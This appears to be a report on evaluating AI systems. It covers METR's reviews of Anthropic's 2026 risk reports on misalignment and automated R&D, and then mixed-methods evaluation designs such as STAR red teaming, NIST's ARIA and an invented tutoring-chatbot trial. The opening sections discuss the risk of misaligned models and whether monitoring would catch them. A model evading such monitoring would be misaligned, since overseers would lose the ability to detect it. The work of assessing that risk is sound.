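The survey also covered only one route to the danger. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research, progress could accelerate enormously without full automation. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons, but gave no argument for doing so. METR thinks the proxy is probably sound but wants to see the argument.

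METR rated the strength of Anthropic's reasoning separately from whether it agreed with the claims:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

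In its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the last claim based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because, even after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a key field. The lack of such reports is good evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it released the model, and it is unavailable for models that a company uses only internally.

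### METR's October review

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The estimate for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because the best task-based tests had saturated. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

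Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the first of these estimates for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

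They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". One reason was that they were not confident its methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result is worth little if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose an assessment concludes "low risk" for 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that a model was dangerous should, after a "low" result, still put it at

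(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

If the assessment passed only 5% of dangerous models, the same result would reduce the chance to about 0.6%.

The other reason concerned Anthropic's monitoring of its models. Examples in the internal version of the report that were withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

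METR agreed that the risk was low because the model's capabilities were limited. That argument gets weaker with each new model and will eventually fail, and saturated tests make it hard to notice when it does. A developer that wants to keep calling the risk low will increasingly need evidence about safeguards and alignment, the areas where the reviewers found the report inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

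### What the EU Code accepts as an estimate

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. Under Measure 3.4, these estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative".

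The Code's examples of how to express an estimate include a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical"; a matrix that pairs a verbal probability with a verbal impact, such as "unlikely" with "high"; and a table that combines percentages with damage in euros. A label like Anthropic's "very low" is therefore an acceptable format.

This flexibility is sensible, because a company with no good basis for a number would otherwise have to invent one. A risk of "0.3%" based only on a hunch would look more scientific than "low" without being better supported. However, the flexibility also lets two companies mean very different things by the same word. In Anthropic's survey, "unlikely" covered everything below 50%, but most readers of a report on catastrophic risk would expect it to mean a much lower probability.

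The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories, when they decide which risks are acceptable, to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. A company can still describe its estimate in words, but it should be able to say what observation would move a model into the next tier. "Could replace an entry-level researcher" meets that standard only if the company also specifies which tasks the model would have to do, how well, and with how much supervision.

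### Making judgment easier to check

The best argument for expert judgment is that it can use evidence no test covers. No benchmark score reflects the months of public use without a credible report of automated research, or the withheld examples that changed the reviewers' view of Anthropic's monitoring. An expert can also notice that a model chose the wrong measure of success, even when nobody had written a test for that mistake. Excluding such evidence would not make a decision more objective, because someone would still have to interpret a saturated test.

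The case against relying on expert judgment is that outsiders can rarely check how an expert got from the evidence to the conclusion, and small choices can change the result even when everyone acts in good faith. In Anthropic's survey, these choices included the answer options, the label above the question and whom to contact again. Experts with good access can also disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

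Independent reviewers are the most obvious remedy, and the arrangements with METR have developed quickly. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic could veto publication of the reviews of the February report and the August misalignment section. For the November assessments, METR described only a right for Anthropic to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose when Anthropic used that right.

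METR also had much more access in November, but this did not make its conclusions easier for others to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It listed the kinds of evidence that were redacted in a table, but readers have to trust its interpretation of that evidence.

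In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to relying on that kind of trust. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could judge for themselves what the evidence means. They could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. The November assessment suggests redactions can remove exactly the evidence readers need most, so publication can't fully replace a trusted reviewer.

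Before sending out a survey, companies can write down which answers would change their decision and how they will handle unclear ones. Anthropic could have had someone who didn't know the respondents' answers interview all 16 of them, instead of contacting only five. A company can also reasonably change a threshold, as Anthropic did for automated research in the August report, but it should then publish its conclusion under both the old and new versions so that readers can tell whether the model or the standard changed.

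Dissent is most useful if the company records it before discussing it. A table with each respondent's first answer, final answer and reason for changing would have taken half a page in the risk report and shown that one respondent never answered. The table would not need names, and leaving them out would make it easier for employees to disagree with their employer.

Another advantage of numerical forecasts is that a company can score them later. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If Opus 4.6 did not become a drop-in replacement by the survey question's three-month deadline, a forecast of 45% would score 0.45² ≈ 0.20 and a forecast of 1% would score 0.0001. A company can't tell from one question who has good judgment, since the more confident forecaster may have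 been lucky. After several dozen questions, it would have some idea of whose forecasts to take seriously, provided it had defined each event clearly enough to settle whether the event happened.

None of this helps much if a decision is due and the experts still disagree. The company can treat the model as if it had the capability and apply the stricter safeguards until there is good evidence that it doesn't need them. This will sometimes cause expense and delay for a harmless model, but a company that adopts this rule in advance has less reason to go back to the five people who gave the inconvenient answer.

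## Planning an evaluation that combines both kinds of method

Before collecting any data, evaluators can choose a decision rule, decide which kind of method to use first, and plan how to connect the results.

John Creswell and Vicki Plano Clark's textbook *Designing and Conducting Mixed Methods Research* is the source of the usual terms for such plans. *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* summarizes the textbook's three basic designs. Each design has a qualitative and a quantitative part, called strands, and the designs differ in how they order the strands.

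| Design | Order of work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory sequential | Qualitative work first, to find out what to measure | Researchers interviewed 27 people about prescribing by hospital pharmacists, then used the themes to write a survey for 274. |
| Explanatory sequential | Quantitative work first, then qualitative work to explain the result | Researchers gave 361 nurses a questionnaire about continuing education, then interviewed 25 nurses. |
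| Convergent | Both at once, then a comparison | Researchers surveyed and interviewed people caring for stroke survivors about how they cope. |

The pharmacist and nurse studies appear in *How to … do mixed‐methods research*, and the caregiver study in *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors*. The online shop followed an explanatory design without planning to, because the former clerk read the transcripts only after the shop had its pass rate. *Using mixed methods for genetic counseling research* calls this an emergent design, as opposed to a fixed design, which researchers choose at the outset. Researchers can also embed qualitative work in an experiment. *Mixed methods in pre-hospital research* gives the example of a randomized trial during which researchers also study how the treatment works and how patients experience it.

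In 1989, Jennifer Greene, Valerie Caracelli and Wendy Graham distinguished five purposes for mixing methods. The shop could have any of them:

- Triangulation checks whether different methods give the same answer. The shop could compare what customers remember about the offer of credit with the transcripts.
- Complementarity examines different sides of one thing, such as how often the agent pushes credit and how customers experience it.
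- Development uses the results of one method to design the other, as when the clerk's notes become a scanner's rubric.
- Initiation looks for contradictions that raise new questions. Some customers might give five stars to an agent that misled them.
- Expansion uses different methods for different parts of a question, such as a trial for the agent's effect and interviews for customers' reasons.

The purpose affects how closely the strands should interact. For triangulation, the people coding the transcripts should not know the survey results, or they may find what they expect. For development, they have to know the earlier results.

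### Turning open-ended probing into a repeatable test

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes exploratory evaluations, such as open-ended probing, from directed ones, which run a specific test. Exploration can suggest what to test, but its results are hard to compare because every red teamer tries something different.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) made the probing more repeatable by generating the instructions from a template. Software chose a rule for the chatbot to break, how aggressive the red teamer should be, and a situation to act out, such as looking for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also chose a demographic group to target. The red teamers chose the topic and how to conduct the conversation. In January 2024, 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations. Another team could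 give the same instructions to other people to test the next model.

Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations before giving an opinion. Unlike the ratings alone, the explanations showed where the rules were unclear, for example on whether a story about discrimination "promotes" stereotypes.

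For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes combined, annotators from the targeted group found violations in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for other annotators, but its tables give 38% or 39%, which is closer to the separate results for the two rules (40% or 41%). When the rules were analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant only for hate speech.

Because software chose the groups at random, the researchers could also compare failures across them. The combination of race and gender predicted the chatbot's failures better than the sum of their separate effects, so testing for racism and sexism one at a time would have missed part of the pattern.

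STAR took its rules from a company's safety policy rather than from open-ended exploration, which may have left gaps. The researchers compared samples of STAR's conversations with conversations that real users had flagged as undesirable. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, but only about 1% of STAR's did. A team that first reads complaints about its own product is less likely to overlook such a large category. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise when they must follow a template, and suggest offering the template as a starting point.

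Testers can also help improve the categories. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an October 2024 exercise in which red teamers attacked office software under six risk categories and then assessed how useful the categories were.

### NIST's ARIA program

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a convergent design in the pilot of its ARIA program. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss a TV series without spoilers. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones, and a spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information.

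In model testing, the applications answered a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, and in field testing, people used them for ordinary purposes. Annotators then answered questions about the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined the answers in a "measurement tree". It converted every answer to a risk score from 0 to 10 and mostly averaged the scores at each level of the tree. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores. The published examples cover one application for each task:

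| Risk score | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The tree lets readers see how an overall score was calculated and recalculate it differently. Averaging the three tests, for example, would give the meal planner about 4.2 instead of 6.3. But these scores demonstrate the method more than they assess the applications. Greenberg and colleagues had only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, did not calculate the scores' uncertainty, and warn against using the scores to rank models. Some questions may not have worked either. The annotators' score for superfluous information did not distinguish between the three applications, which all received 4.69 in red teaming and about 7.4 in field testing.

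ARIA also makes little use of its qualitative material. According to NIST (2025), the questionnaires asked field testers to explain some of their answers and red teamers to describe their strategies, but the scores include only the answers that NIST could convert to numbers.

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to measure to what extent they occur in regular use. They envisage hundreds or thousands of field testers who return over days or weeks. Several of them worked on the design of NIST's ARIA program, which has not reached that scale. Its resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists only material related to the pilot. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that NIST launched another evaluation program in July 2026, which will begin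 with quantum science, genomics and public safety.

### Connecting the strands

Researchers who collect both kinds of data often don't connect them properly, a step called integration. *Qualitative research reporting in genetic counseling* found that mixed-methods papers in its field commonly had difficulty with integration. Many studies also don't explain their design. Of the 34 science education studies reviewed in *Use of mixed methods research in intervention studies*, only four explained their design in detail, and one of those used the wrong name for it.

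In 2013, Fetters, Curry and Creswell described four ways to integrate qualitative and quantitative methods. Researchers can use one strand to choose the sample for the other (connecting), use its results to design the other's data collection (building), analyze both sets of data together (merging), or link the strands at several points (embedding).

One way to combine the methods is to use scores to choose which cases to read. In a study of stroke caregivers, researchers divided people by whether a treatment had reduced their depression, then explored both groups to explain the difference. An evaluator can likewise compare an agent's successful and failed runs at the same task. Extreme scores are partly luck, so it helps to choose people or agents that did unusually well or badly on two tests instead of one.

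Researchers can also turn codes into variables by giving each transcript a 1 when a code applies and a 0 when it does not. They can then compare the code with test scores or other data. This works well for transcripts, which record everything the agent wrote. It is riskier for interviews, because a customer who never mentioned feeling rushed may not have been asked about it.

Researchers can also use a table called a joint display to put each number beside the evidence that might explain it. *Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Results in Health Science Mixed Methods Research* examined 19 joint displays. The most common types matched statistics with themes or compared quantitative and qualitative results side by side. A joint display also helps researchers check their analysis, because an empty cell shows where a number has no explanation or a theme has no number.

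### When the strands disagree

When the quantitative and qualitative results conflict, evaluators should check whether one of the instruments is faulty, whether the two strands cover different people or situations, and whether the concept means something different in each before trusting the number or the more vivid transcript. They should check both strands with equal care, even if only one produced an unwelcome result.

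ARIA's meal planner is a good practice case. It scored 6.30 for risk in model testing but 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the application struggled with single automated prompts, or the prompts did not resemble real use.

NIST's detailed scores make the first reason unlikely to be the main one. Annotators answered the same five questions about both kinds of conversation, and their answers average 6.30 for model testing and 2.84 for field testing. The gap is therefore just as large without users' opinions.

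The prompts are a more likely cause. Seven of the eight asked about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and the last asked whether the ingredients should include cheese. Some referred to earlier messages ("Actually, this is what I meant"), which would be confusing if the software sent each prompt separately. NIST could test this by having people type the same prompts in a normal conversation. The samples were small, so chance may also have contributed.

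The same data contain a disagreement that may come from differing definitions. Field testers found the meal planner helpful, but annotators gave its field conversations a fairly high risk score, 5.12, for out-of-date information. Both can be right, because people can find an answer helpful without knowing it is out of date. Averaging the two scores would hide the disagreement. If the checks find no fault, evaluators should report both results and say what further evidence could decide between them.

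### A tutoring chatbot, from question to report

Suppose a school district wants to know whether a tutoring chatbot helps 14-year-olds understand linear equations. This example and all its results are invented.

The question needs a comparison, so the district asks whether students who use the chatbot for an eight-week unit understand equations better than students who use the schools' existing homework website. After consulting teachers and research on mathematics education, the evaluators define understanding equations as being able to solve unfamiliar ones without help, explain why a step works, and find the mistake in a wrong solution. One teacher objects that solving routine equations quickly is also a kind of understanding. The evaluators keep their definition but agree to report results on routine questions separately.

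The sample is 600 students from 24 classes, including students with low grades and students still learning English. Within each class, the evaluators randomly assign half the students to the chatbot.

Before the trial, two teachers read 80 pilot sessions, watch ten students at work, and develop a codebook from what they observe. The code "answer copied" applies if a student asks for a solution, gets it, and hands in the same steps without trying the problem or asking about it. A transcript doesn't include what the student handed in, so the evaluators link each session to the homework. A scanner applies the code to all sessions, and two people code a random sample of 400 so that the evaluators can correct the scanner's errors.

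All students will take a supervised test without the chatbot. It has 12 routine questions like those in the homework and 8 new ones based on the definition of understanding. The teachers consider 5 percentage points on the new questions the smallest gain worth paying for. The district therefore adopts this rule before the trial:

- If the 95% confidence interval for the gain lies entirely above zero, buy the chatbot.
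- If it lies entirely below 5 points, do not buy it.
- Otherwise, extend the trial.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term "human uplift studies" for trials that measure how access to AI affects people's performance. To plan such a trial, the district could consult *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which adapts established standards from medicine, economics and other fields and adds a principle on transparency, repeatability and verification.

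After eight weeks, the average scores are:

| | Chatbot | Homework website | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole test | 69% | 61% | +8 points |
| 12 routine questions | 82% | 68% | +14 points |
| 8 new questions | 50% | 51% | −1 point |

Scores on the whole test suggest that the chatbot works, but the scanner's corrected results show that students copied answers in 40% of 9,000 sessions. The evaluators check the test first and find that the entire gain comes from questions that resemble the homework. Students could have made that gain by learning to repeat the steps they had copied.

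To learn more, the evaluators interview 24 students from the chatbot group, six from each combination of high or low scores on the new questions and frequent or rare copying. Each student also explains one solution from their own homework. The joint display combines the results:

| Result | What interviews and earlier records add | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine questions: +14 points | Several students recited the steps correctly but could not explain them. | The chatbot improved routine work. |
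| New questions: −1 point (95% confidence interval −5 to +3) | Students often tried a memorized step that did not fit the equation. | The trial found no gain in understanding as defined. |
| Copying in 40% of sessions | Some students handed in the answer, then studied it later. | The code combines two behaviors, so the evaluators should split it and recode the sessions. |
| New questions: 40% for the 100 students who copied most, 55% for the other 200 | The frequent copiers had been 12 points behind before the trial. Some said they copied because they were lost. | Copying may be more a sign of difficulty than a cause of it. |

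The frequent copiers finished 15 points behind, but the last row shows that they started 12 points behind, so the evaluators can't conclude that copying did much harm. They could test whether it did by randomly giving some students a version of the chatbot that shows a full solution only after the student has tried the problem.

Because the confidence interval is entirely below 5 points, the district does not buy the chatbot in its present form. The district's report includes the definition, the teacher's objection, the codebook, the scanner's error rates, the results for both kinds of question, the decision rule, and the date the district adopted that rule. It also describes the students who copied answers and still did well, since they don't fit the simplest explanation.

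The eight new questions were enough to settle the decision, but the district's ordinary test might have contained only routine questions. The evaluators needed the conceptual work to write the new ones, and they needed the transcripts and interviews to suggest a better chatbot.

### Costs, participants and when a score is enough

This work takes time. In STAR, the conversations and annotations took 3,236 hours, or about 23 minutes per conversation, not counting the analysis. For the tutoring study, suppose that reading or coding a session takes ten minutes and that each interview takes five hours, including preparation and analysis. Two people would together need about 27 hours for the pilot sessions and 133 hours for the 400 coded ones, and the interviews would take 120 hours. The total, 280 hours, is seven weeks of full-time work for one person, and running the trial would add to that.

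A smaller team could start with 30 transcripts and a few interviews and add a trial only if the decision justifies it. Schwartz and colleagues observe that people often skip specifying a problem because they expect it to take too long for too little benefit. In the tutoring example, specifying the problem is one of the steps that take the least effort, and skipping it could have led the district to buy the wrong product.

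The district needs someone who knows the subject, someone who can design the trial and analyze the numbers, and someone who can interview teenagers without leading them. One person may fill several of these roles. Students and teachers should help define what counts as understanding and interpret the results. They should include students who struggle, because those students may use the chatbot differently. *AI Measurement as a Stakeholder-Engaged Design Practice*, a 2025 FAccT tutorial, likewise aims to combine scholarly expertise with the experience of the people affected. Participants should have more say when the stakes are higher. Schwartz and colleagues cite an Alan Turing Institute workbook in which involvement ranges from informing people to giving them real power, in proportion to a project's possible risks and impacts. Research with minors also needs consent and an ethics review.

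A score can be enough, for instance when a team only wants to know how many questions on a fixed benchmark a model answers correctly. NIST treats the model's accuracy on the larger population of similar questions as a separate measure, and estimating it requires statistics but no interviews. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance on automated tests for such teams.

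A score alone can also be enough for routine checks once a fuller evaluation has shown what the score measures. The district could use new questions of the same type to compare next year's version of the chatbot with this year's. It should read transcripts again if the homework changes, if students start using the chatbot differently, or if the developer has seen the questions and could have trained the chatbot to teach the answers.
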